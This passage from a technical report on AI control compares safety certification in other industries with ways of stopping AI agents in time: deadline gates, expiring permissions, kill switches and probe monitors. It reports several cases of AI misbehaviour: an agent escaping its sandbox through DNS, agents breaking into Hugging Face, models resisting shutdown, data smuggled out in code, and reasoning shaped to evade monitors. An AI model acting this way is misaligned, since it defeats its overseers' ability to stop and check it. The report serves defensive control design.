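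Companies that write operating systems or communication software for aircraft want to sell the same product to several manufacturers. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one way to do so without repeating the whole approval. It builds on DO-178B, a standard that lists the objectives aircraft software has to meet.

For each objective, the developer states whether it claims full, partial or no credit. Full credit means the buyer only has to meet the developer's assumptions. For partial credit, the developer has to explain what work remains.

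The FAA reviews a component as part of a real project and issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as they respect the letter's limitations and no new concerns arise. If anyone changes the component, the letter no longer applies.

This credit mostly doesn't cover timing. The FAA lists timing analysis among the tasks a component's developer typically can't complete, and requires the buyer to verify timing and memory use on the specific computer. The same code runs more slowly on a slower processor, or when other programs compete for the same memory.

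The developers of RTEMS, an open-source real-time operating system, ran into this problem when a reviewer suggested that they consider the circular. Huber explains in *Consider FAA AC 20-148* that performance requirements normally set a time limit for an operation, but this is hard to promise for software that runs on many different computers.

The developer can still make the buyer's timing work easier. Under the circular, the developer supplies its test cases, procedures and results, particularly for tests the buyer has to repeat. It also has to analyse behaviour that could cause trouble for users, such as delays in passing on data, and describe the effect of every setting. The buyer then knows what to measure and how, and has an earlier result for comparison. Suppliers of AI monitors could easily do the same by delivering their staged attacks and timing scripts with the monitor.

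Reuse also spreads faults, so the developer has to keep a list of its buyers and set up a way for them to share problem reports. The component may lose its reusable status if the FAA orders a safety fix for any system that contains it.

Newer aircraft often run many programs on one shared computing platform instead of giving each its own box. The industry's guidance for this is DO-297, and the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular, explains how to apply it. DO-297 divides the main work into four tasks:

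1. Develop the platform, and document how programs may use it.
2. Check each program's use of computing resources against the platform's rules.
3. Verify that the whole set of programs fits those rules and that the platform is configured correctly.
4. Integrate the system into the aircraft.

Credit from one task can reduce the work in the next. This depends on what DO-297 calls *composability*, meaning that adding a program doesn't invalidate any requirement already verified for the existing programs. A platform can do this by giving each program a fixed share of time. Suppose it works in cycles of 100 milliseconds, and the brake program always gets the first 30. A new maintenance program can use the last 20 without affecting the brake program, so its earlier timing results still hold. If the programs instead took turns as work arrived, the manufacturer would have to time the brake program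 again.

However much credit the FAA has granted, the company seeking approval is still responsible for showing that everything works together. An approved platform may also be unsuitable for a particular aircraft. The draft warns that programs running together can conflict over shared resources or behave unexpectedly. An AI monitor on a shared GPU has the same problem unless it has reserved capacity.

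### Railways: three levels of safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. In European railway signalling, EN 50129 distinguishes three kinds. A generic product safety case covers a product such as a signalling computer, wherever it is used. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as that computer configured for one country's signalling rules. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, such as the signals and points at one station.

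The higher levels save work at the lower ones. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, lets a project's safety case refer to existing generic cases so nobody has to repeat the assessment. Approval can also cross borders through *cross-acceptance*, in which one authority accepts a product and others then accept it without further assessment. According to the 2024 draft of CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, cross-acceptance is meant for generic products and generic applications, not specific applications.

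Response times illustrate the reason. EN 50129 divides the response much as ISO 26262 does, into a *fault detection time* and a *negation time*, which lasts until the system is in a safe state. Suppose a signalling computer needs at most 1 second for the first and 0.5 seconds for the second. Both figures can go into the generic product safety case. In those 1.5 seconds, a train travels 67 metres on a line where trains run at 160 km/h, and 125 metres on a high-speed line at 300 km/h. The length of track between the signal and the danger depends on the station, so whether it is enough can be settled only in the specific safety case.

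This division would suit AI monitors. The monitor and the central stop could each have a generic case with a declared response time and stated conditions. A generic application might be "coding agents without access to customer data". Each deployment would then need only a short specific case covering its tools, permissions, staff and time limit.

### Proven in use

A part that has worked for years without trouble seems to need no further testing. Safety standards accept this *proven-in-use* argument, but they ask for a great many operating hours. If a part has never failed, the hours needed to support a claimed failure rate are:

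hours = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ failure rate

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International gives one dangerous failure in 10 million hours as the figure for SIL 3, the second-highest safety level in IEC 61508. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 30 million operating hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 devices running for a year. If there has been one dangerous failure, it takes 47 million hours.

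For its highest safety level, ISO 26262 requires a rate below one incident in a billion hours, but with only 70% confidence. Demonstrating this still takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident, or three years of driving by a million cars at 400 hours a year each.

Operating hours count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed and reported a failure. This seriously weakens the evidence for shutdown mechanisms, which spend nearly all their time waiting. For equipment that seldom has to act, the relevant number is how often it was called on, so a kill switch used twice in ten years has produced only two results. To show that a stop works in time on 99.9% of occasions, an operator would need the same 2,995 successes as in a planned test.

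A new version of a program normally starts again at zero operating hours. Changing one line can create a fault that the old version never had, and 30 million hours of running the old version provide no evidence about that fault. The count also restarts when identical software is put to a new use, because the new use may supply larger numbers, send them at a different speed or call a function that earlier users left switched off.

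This argument is therefore unlikely to work for rare failures of AI monitors. A monitor that runs in 1,000 deployments for three months accumulates about 2.2 million hours of operation. Even with no failures, that supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about one per 730,000 hours, and by then the supplier may well have replaced the model inside the monitor.

### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. The manufacturer had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

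One function in the software had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight because Ariane 4 had needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed became too large for the space the software had reserved for it, so the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

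The engineers had known that seven values could cause an error of this kind. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that the value that failed had a large margin, which was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. In the system tests, the engineers simulated the unit instead of using a real one, partly because it was already considered fully qualified. The board concluded that a test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

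The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). The manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from earlier machines. The older Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

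Timing played a part in two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. After the operator entered a treatment, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an experienced operator corrected a mistake within those eight seconds, the screen showed the correction but part of the software missed it. The machine could then fire a very strong beam without the equipment meant to spread it out. One patient had been prescribed 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, too fast for any operator to intervene.

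The Therac-20 software turned out to contain the same fault, but there it had only blown fuses because the hardware prevented the overdose. The machine's years of safe operation were therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and very little evidence about the software alone. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out remaining software errors on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. Later corrections included an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse.

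An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake. Suppose a monitor has a clean record over two years in which a person had to approve every payment. If the operator credits the monitor for that record and removes the approvals, it loses the protection that may have produced the record. The operator would first need to test the monitor on decoy payments with the approvals switched off.

Here is what the different fields allow an installer to carry over:

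| Field | What is approved | What carries over | What is always re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | light curtains, relays, controllers and other certified parts | declared maximum times, under the conditions in the safety manual | the stopping time of the finished machine |
| Process plants | certified sensors, logic units and valves | declared times for each part | the installed function, including how long the valve takes to close |
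| Cars | an element developed for an assumed vehicle | the supplier's evidence, if its assumptions hold | the response to faults in the actual car |
| Aircraft, software components | one unchanged version, accepted in a certified product | credit for the software objectives it meets, plus test procedures | timing and memory use on the new computer |
| Aircraft, shared platforms | the platform and the programs on it | earlier results for each program, if the platform keeps programs separate | the configuration of the whole set, and its integration into the aircraft |
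| Railways | generic products and generic applications | the generic safety cases | the specific installation |

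## Designing a stop whose time limit does not depend on the model

The watchdogs in a safety network halt a machine whenever a message arrives late, so the network's designers don't have to find the slowest possible message by testing. An operator can put similar time limits around an AI agent. The tests then have to show that the limits are enforced, which takes much less work than timing every new model and monitor.

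### A deadline with a default stop

Suppose a *gate*, a program between an agent and its tools, sends every action to a monitor for approval before it runs. The gate blocks any action the monitor has not approved by a deadline the operator sets. If the deadline is two seconds, no action waits longer than that (plus a few milliseconds for the gate itself), and none runs without approval. This holds whether the monitor takes 50 milliseconds, takes an hour or has crashed.

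The operator can test the gate without a misbehaving model by switching the monitor off, and then by delaying its approvals to just under and just over two seconds, and observing what the gate does each time. A late approval must have no effect, even if the agent has since requested the same action again.

The drawback is that the gate blocks some harmless actions. If 0.1% of checks overrun and the agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, the gate blocks ten of them. The filter in *Gate AI* would overrun about this often with a deadline of 0.685 seconds, its 99.9th percentile latency. The agent can usually try again, and if overruns were independent, an action would be blocked twice in a row only about once in 100 days. In practice, overruns cluster when the monitor is overloaded, and retries add to the load.

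Some products have the opposite default. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, an outside threat detection system can check each tool call before it happens. Microsoft says the call goes ahead if no verdict arrives within one second, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. Under this default, ten actions a day would go ahead unchecked with the figures above, and anyone who can slow the monitor down could also get past it.

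By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library lets a run continue if a check fails to execute. A strict mode raises an error instead. The documentation calls the default "fail-safe", which can mislead because a machinery engineer would expect that word to mean a stop. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks on the user's input run alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used a tool when a check flags the input. To run the checks first, developers have to switch on a separate mode.

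A deadline inside another deadline can also change the default outcome. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, can call an outside check before it accepts a request. *Dynamic Admission Control* gives the check 10 seconds by default, and operators can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. SUSE explains that when the time runs out, Kubernetes either ignores the check or rejects the request, depending on the policy.

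Smith (2021), in *VPA webhook timeout prevents all pods from starting*, reported a case where a check's timeout was too long. Kubernetes should have ignored the check if it was slow or unreachable and started the programs anyway, but the whole request failed before the check timed out, so nothing could start. The mistake only stopped work, but if the outer default had been to continue, it could have let unchecked actions through.

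A default stop limits the response time only if a mechanism enforces it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its staff also sets a deadline with a default stop, but it relies on people to carry it out, and in the September incident nobody ended the run for two and a half hours.

### Permissions that expire

To stop a running agent, an operator usually sends a stop order, which may arrive late or not at all. An *expiring permission* avoids this problem. The agent can act only while it holds the permission, which lapses after a short time unless an issuer renews it. The issuer stops the agent by refusing the next renewal.

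Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds, and the issuer renews it just before it receives the stop order. The agent can then start new actions for another 60 seconds. If the gate's clock is one second behind the issuer's, the gate accepts the permission for one second longer. An action that starts at the last moment can run for up to 30 seconds before the system kills it. So:

stop time ≤ permission length + clock error + longest running action

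With these figures, the limit is 60 + 1 + 30 = 91 seconds, regardless of the model's speed or intentions. If the connection to the issuer breaks, the agent can't renew its permission, so it stops.

The system must enforce each of the limit's three terms. The gate must check the expiry time at every action and refuse all requests if its clock may be off by more than a second. The system must kill any action after 30 seconds, so a two-hour backup has to run in smaller steps or under a separate rule. If the gate cached valid permissions for 35 seconds, as OpenAI's Control Room does, the limit would rise to 126 seconds.

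Testers can check all this with a script that tries an expired permission, a deliberately wrong clock and an action that never ends. They need to repeat these tests when somebody changes the gate, the issuer or the way the system kills actions.

Shorter permissions make the issuer more critical. If 1,000 agents each renew after 30 seconds, the issuer handles about 33 renewals a second, and an outage longer than 30 seconds begins to shut down healthy agents. Cutting the permission to 10 seconds, with renewal after five, lowers the time limit from 91 seconds to 41, but it raises the load to 200 renewals a second and means that an outage of just over five seconds can shut down healthy agents.

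The right length for the stop depends on the time limit for the harm. The invoice agent in the earlier example had a limit of two minutes, so a 91-second stop leaves 29 seconds to notice the problem and order the stop. The customer-service agent had 15 minutes, so the same stop leaves almost 13 and a half minutes.

Many agents hold long-lasting permissions. Okta, which manages logins for companies, sells a kill switch that stops an agent from getting new tokens. Existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them separately, so an agent with a one-hour token could keep its access for almost an hour after someone uses the kill switch.

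### Other ways to stop an agent

A *revocation list* names the keys that services should no longer accept. A service that misses an update to the list keeps accepting a withdrawn key, whereas an agent that misses a renewal loses its access. The operator must therefore limit how old each service's copy of the list can be. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics*, a self-published specification, allows at most 60 seconds for a kill-switch order to spread and requires a way to verify that the order has reached every part.

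A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that allows an agent to keep running. If the signal stops for a set time, the agent's machine shuts the agent down. TechTarget recommends this kind of behaviour in case the network connection to the kill switch fails. Heartbeats resemble expiring permissions, but the agent's own machine enforces the time limit, so an agent that takes over the machine could keep running without the signal.

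Stopping a process often begins with a request to exit. Kubernetes normally gives a program 30 seconds to save its work before ending it by force. This grace period is useful when an agent has a harmless fault, but an agent that is stealing data could use the 30 seconds to send more. An operator can set the grace period to zero for security alerts and accept that some work will be lost.

Network isolation cuts the agent off from other systems but leaves its program running. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a transfer already under way may continue. A power cut stops a machine within a fraction of a second unless a backup battery takes over, but it does not stop jobs the agent started on other machines.

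| Mechanism | What sets the longest delay | Documented time | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | permission length, clock error and longest action | chosen by the operator; 91 s in the example | open connections that the gate doesn't check |
| Revocation list | age of the oldest copy still in use | at most 60 s in AEGIS | use of a withdrawn key at a service with an old copy |
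| Heartbeat | allowed silence, plus the time to shut down | chosen by the operator | an agent that controls its own machine |
| Process termination | grace period, then forced end | 30 s grace by default in Kubernetes | jobs on other machines |
| Network isolation | slowest firewall to apply the rule | no general default | local work and some open connections |
| Power cut | backup power | no general default | everything on other machines |

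These mechanisms work best together. TechTarget prefers pushing a stop order to agents over having them check for one at intervals, because a pushed order usually arrives sooner. But a pushed order can be lost, so pushing alone doesn't limit how long a stop can take. If the agents' permissions also expire, most stops take about a second, and an agent that never receives the order still stops within 91 seconds.

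### Handing over to a simpler controller

An aircraft can't stop by switching off its controls, so engineers use *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over when a complex one approaches a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and that Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

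*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a complex controller and its backup to a learner and an instructor in a car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner drives most of the time, but the instructor has to take over while there is still room to stop.

Engineers can calculate that point without knowing what the complex controller will do. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, they first find all the states from which the backup can keep the system safe, then shrink this region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of one time step.

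Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and must not cross a fence. Its monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds, and the switch to the backup takes another 0.2. In those 0.3 seconds, the drone can fly 6 metres. If the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over control at least 46 metres from the fence.

These 46 metres are enough for any autopilot, however erratic, because the calculation uses the drone's top speed. If faster motors raised that speed to 30 metres per second, the drone would need 99 metres, even with the same autopilot.

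ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), standardizes this approach and is written mainly for drones. The designer sets a trigger threshold inside the safe limits and must account for all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. These include the time to detect the crossing, select a backup, start it, switch to it and complete the recovery. The backup must have its output ready when the monitor selects it.

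To verify the timing, the designer writes these requirements into the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, then checks them with accepted engineering methods. For the drone, engineers could replace the autopilot with a script that flies straight at the fence at full speed, just after a position check, and time each step. They also have to show that a monitor and a backup are both available everywhere the drone will fly, because the safety guarantee applies only where both are available.

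Operators of AI agents would like to replace a model without having the stop approved again. ASTM designed the 2021 edition so that manufacturers can similarly upgrade the complex part after certification with few changes to the approval. The complex part can also be a person, as in ASTM's example of a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

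The backup traditionally has to be simple enough to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Such checks take time too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that conditions worked out in advance are quick to check but can be so cautious that the backup takes over too often, while proving safety during operation needs more computing. Under one approach in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system can return at any time to the last plan it found safe. A check that overruns then has the same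 effect as a refused approval.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as a safety layer for physical systems that contain large AI models. Simplex is harder to apply to an agent that works only with software. A simple program can check a drone's position against a fence. It can also stop an agent from sending more than 20 e-mails a minute or writing to unknown addresses, but it can't reliably detect stolen data in an e-mail. The backup is also difficult, because an agent halted during a transfer between two accounts may have debited one without crediting the other. The backup would then have to finish or reverse the transfer.

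### Closing the ways around the gate

The 91-second limit holds only if every route to the outside passes through the gate. In the September incident, OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups, which a gate on tool calls would probably have missed. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet.

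A service may also check a permission only when a connection opens. If an agent logs in to a database when its permission starts, the connection could remain usable for hours. The gate has to check each request or close the connection when the permission expires.

The stop must be outside the agent's reach. If the agent can edit the program that checks its permissions, change the clock or request its own renewals, the limit no longer holds. The issuer and the gate should run on machines for which the agent has no credentials.

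Sub-agents can keep work running past the time limit if each one gets its own full limit. An agent could start a sub-agent in the last second of its permission, and that sub-agent, with a new 60 seconds, could start another just before its time runs out. Each generation adds nearly a minute, and the chain may never end. A sub-agent's permission should therefore expire no later than its parent's, and after a stop order the issuer must refuse renewals for the agent and all its descendants.

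Queued jobs can similarly outlast a stop. An agent might schedule a file transfer for 3 a.m. and store a password with it. The system has to check permission when the job runs, not when the agent creates it.

Testers can try each listed tool and network route from the agent's environment with an expired permission, then repeat this for a helper and a queued job. They may still miss a route that a more capable model finds. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find the hole in its sandbox, and a weaker model might never have found it. The assumption that nothing gets around the gate therefore depends on the model, even though the arithmetic doesn't.

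### A limit on stopping is not a limit on noticing

The 91 seconds start when the issuer receives the stop order. If the monitor takes three hours to raise an alert, the response takes at least three hours, however quickly the permissions expire. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, the difference between a 35-second stop and a ten-minute stop would hardly have mattered.

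Making renewal depend on the review can limit part of this delay. Suppose the issuer refuses to renew a permission whenever any of the agent's actions has waited more than 10 minutes for review, and a flagged action triggers a stop order automatically. The agent then stops at most 11 minutes and 31 seconds after any action that the monitor flags within 10 minutes or fails to review by then, which is within the customer-service agent's limit of 15 minutes.

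This guarantees that the monitor's review is prompt, but not that it is correct. If the monitor reviews a theft within a minute and approves it, the issuer will still renew the permission. Measuring the detection rate still requires staged attacks, and the rate can change with the model.

### Products that stop agents

Several companies sell these mechanisms. Fortune (2026) describes ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which catalogues a company's agents, including those on other providers' clouds, and lets an operator pause, redirect or stop any of them. JetStream gives each agent revocable permissions in place of the provider's real keys, so a person can stop one agent without affecting others.

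MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks a stopped agent at every *model proxy* (a server that passes the agent's requests to a model), so the agent can't switch to another proxy. An operator can also restore the agent to its earlier state. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in production, but doesn't say how long a stop takes.

Okta gives no stop time either. Its kill switch is manual, and an administrator must separately disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Until Okta releases automatic triggers, it recommends using monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff to respond faster.

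OW-KAI Technologies' *Agent Kill-Switch* (2026) gives the most precise figure, a stop in less than 500 milliseconds. It breaks the delay into four stages with typical times of about 30, 20, 50 and 200 milliseconds, or 300 in total. But it doesn't explain how the company measured these times, or give the number of runs, the load or the slowest result. It suggests a monthly drill on a test agent, with 500 milliseconds as the pass mark.

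The end point is also doubtful. In the sample code, the agent's own software requests the stop order, calls a function to end its work and then acknowledges the order. The customer has to write that function, which is empty in the published code. An agent that used the sample code unchanged could acknowledge the order in 300 milliseconds and carry on with work it had already started.

Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, which connects the company's monitor to Copilot Studio, contains the closest thing to a published test. Customers enter a fixed phrase that always triggers a block, and the verdict should arrive within a second. This tests the connection, not whether the monitor recognises a real attack. One success is also weak evidence about slow verdicts, which matter because Copilot Studio by default lets the action through if it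 has no verdict after one second. A customer could enter the phrase 59 times, at random times of day and night. If every verdict arrived within a second, that would give a 95/95 bound of one second for this part of the path.

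## Deciding what a new model invalidates

The gate and the expiring permissions keep their time limits whichever model the agent runs on. Most of an operator's other figures come from tests run with one particular model, and developers replace their models every few months. Repeating every test after each replacement would take too long, but some of the old results will no longer be true. A *change impact analysis* records which safety claims a change affects and which tests the operator must repeat.

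### Four kinds of change

The operator first has to work out what has changed. It may be:

- the monitored model
- the monitor's own model
- the hardware and software that run either of them
- the agent's tools and permissions

One release can change several of these. OpenAI released Astra together with a faster version of the Codex harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied a series of public model updates, two of which also changed the model's default instructions. An operator who records only "new model" would miss these changes.

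The analysis then goes like this:

1. Record what changed under each of the four headings, with version numbers.
2. List every figure in the safety argument: the time for each segment, the detection rate and the time limit.
3. Next to each figure, write the condition that makes it valid.
4. Check whether the change affects that condition. If it doesn't, the figure stands. If it alters a known quantity, such as the number of alerts per hour, recalculate the figure. If the figure depends on how the new part behaves, measure it again.
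5. Add up the times and compare the total with the time limit, which may also have changed.

People are most likely to skip the third step. Suppose two operators both allow 30 seconds for running actions. One operator's system kills every action after 30 seconds, while the other chose the figure because the longest action in its tests took 30 seconds. If the new model writes longer scripts, only the first operator can still rely on its figure.

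Here is how the changes usually affect each figure:

| Figure | New monitored model | New model in the monitor | New servers or serving software | New tools or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | stands if the log is outside the agent's control | stands | measure again | measure again for the new tool |
| Scoring | recalculate the queue, then measure again | measure again | measure again | recalculate the queue |
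| Escalation | recalculate from the new number of alerts | recalculate from the new number of alerts | measure again if alerts pass through the new system | recalculate from the new number of alerts |
| Judgement by a person | measure again if traces get longer or harder to read | measure again if the explanations change | stands | measure again for unfamiliar kinds of action |
| Spread of the order | stands if the stop needs no cooperation from the agent | stands | measure again | stands if the new tool goes through the gate |
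| Running actions | stands if the system enforces a maximum | stands | check that the system still enforces the maximum | check the maximum with the new tool |
| Credentials | stands | stands | measure again if the login system changed | measure again for each new kind of key |
| Detection rate | measure again | measure again | re-check on stored examples | measure again for new kinds of attack |
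| Time limit | recalculate | stands | recalculate if the agent works faster | recalculate |

Tests have found that models differ in whether they comply with shutdown, so an old model's cooperation is no evidence about a new one.

The staged tests described earlier can mislead when the operator installs a new model, because their scripted commands give the same result whichever model is installed. Rerunning the old script would appear to confirm the old response time without testing the new model. The testers need a new script based on the new model's *traces* (the records of what it does while it works) that matches their pace, length and style.

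### Busier agents and longer checks

A new model can slow the monitor down even if nobody touches the monitor. Suppose it can check 100 traces a minute. If traces arrive at random and the checks vary in length, the simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a trace's arrival to its verdict:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − load)

The monitor takes an average of 3 seconds at a load of 80 traces a minute and 12 seconds at 95. A 19% increase in the agents' work therefore makes the monitor take four times as long. In this simple model, the 95th percentile is about three times the average, so it rises from about 9 seconds to 36.

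A new model could easily add that much work. In a simulation of delays on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, according to OpenAI. If agents start a new task as soon as they finish one, those running on Astra complete almost 1.9 times as many tasks as those running on Sol. A monitor that received 50 traces a minute from Sol might then receive 94 from Astra, and its average response time would rise from 1.2 seconds to about 10.

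Astra could also make the monitor's work easier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra needed far fewer output tokens than Sol in a test of writing software exploits, and shorter traces take less time to check.

Longer reasoning in the monitor itself reduces its capacity. If each check takes 10% longer, the monitor can handle only 91 traces a minute. At a load of 80 traces a minute, the average time rises from 3 seconds to 5.5. At 95, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing, by about four traces a minute. After an hour, a new trace waits almost three minutes.

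*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports a test of 34 tasks in which a model read a stream of system logs and looked for faults such as memory leaks. In one configuration, a Qwen model spent too long reasoning about unrelated issues, fell behind the live logs and got less than 10% of the answers right.

An operator can estimate the new load by giving the new model a sample of yesterday's tasks, then counting the traces and measuring their length. This works well while the monitor has plenty of spare capacity. Near the limit, the operator has to measure the monitor under the new load, because the formula is too sensitive to small errors in the estimate. If the estimate is 95 traces a minute and the true figure is 97, the average time is 20 seconds instead of 12.

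### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier, like those in the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring. It typically takes the numbers in one layer of the model, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. If the sum reaches a threshold, the probe raises a flag. The developer fits the weights to one model, but a new model may represent the same idea with different numbers.

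There is good evidence that probes often keep working when the model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The measure was the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Across two sets of prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

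In the successors' internal representations, the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But a probe that is 35 degrees off should still keep about 82% of the separation (the cosine of 35 degrees). In the distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's answers, Tsatsos measured 88% to 98%.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also found little movement. It compared an original probe with new probes fitted to 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned (trained further) to play a different character. The new probes differed from the original by about 14 degrees on average.

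A probe can work on an unrelated model if its developer designs it for that. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each piece of text by the distances between the model's internal activity on that text and its activity on several hundred shared examples. These lists of distances are comparable even between models with completely different internals. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their performance above chance. At that rate, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 on its own model would score at least 0.84 on another. On one set of trivia questions, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

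The evidence against transfer mostly concerns fine-tuning. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two small open models. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, while *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Probes for private information degraded most, and those that predict whether the model will refuse a request degraded least. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but represented differently. Duan recommends checking probes again by default after any fine-tuning.

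But a stable AUC doesn't show that the monitor still works as intended, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but many more harmless ones reach the threshold. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then left the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while the AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

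In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1% to 15%, which could make responses much slower even though the classifier is as fast as before. Suppose it screens 400 harmless traces a minute and passes the flagged ones to an investigator that can handle ten a minute. At a 1% false-alarm rate, four cases arrive each minute, and the formula above gives an average of 10 seconds. At 15%, 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows until someone intervenes, and a real attack would wait in it too.

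The opposite failure is harder to notice. When Mistral's 7B chat model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. Staff dealing with fewer false alarms might well have taken the change for an improvement.

The operator can easily reset the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the value at which the probe again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts and got the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases where they report the result. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 prompts take under two minutes. The operator still has to test the probe on harmful prompts, because this procedure controls only the false-alarm rate.

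Duan repaired probes by converting the new model's activity into the old model's terms, which restored enough of the AUC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried a version of this repair, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who uses this repair should therefore also reset the threshold.

An old probe can't be trusted on a new model if the developer used that probe to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid internal activity that a probe flagged. The models' activity shifted until the unchanged probe no longer detected harmful answers, although newly fitted probes still could. Operators who buy a model should ask its developer whether any of the probes they rely on were used to train it.

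The evidence so far comes from open models much smaller than Astra, and mostly from single prompts or short answers rather than days of agent work. It supports reusing a probe as a starting point, with a new threshold and a new detection test, but not reusing the old detection rate.

### Astra's reasoning reveals less

Duan notes that a monitor that reads text is easier to move to a new model than one that reads internal activity. But the text monitor still depends on what the new model writes. Many monitors rely on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

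OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model monitors Astra by answering questions about what it did. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when they saw only the reasoning and when they saw reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production monitoring does. Most of the loss in the reasoning-only tests came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, the gap mostly closed.

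Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods, such as image data. Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the theft, and a later model may be better at it.

OpenAI also told the models how to write their reasoning, for instance without certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.

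If a new model produces shorter reasoning, the monitor has less to read, so its checks may get faster while it misses more. An operator who re-measured only the response time would then record an improvement and overlook the decline in detection.

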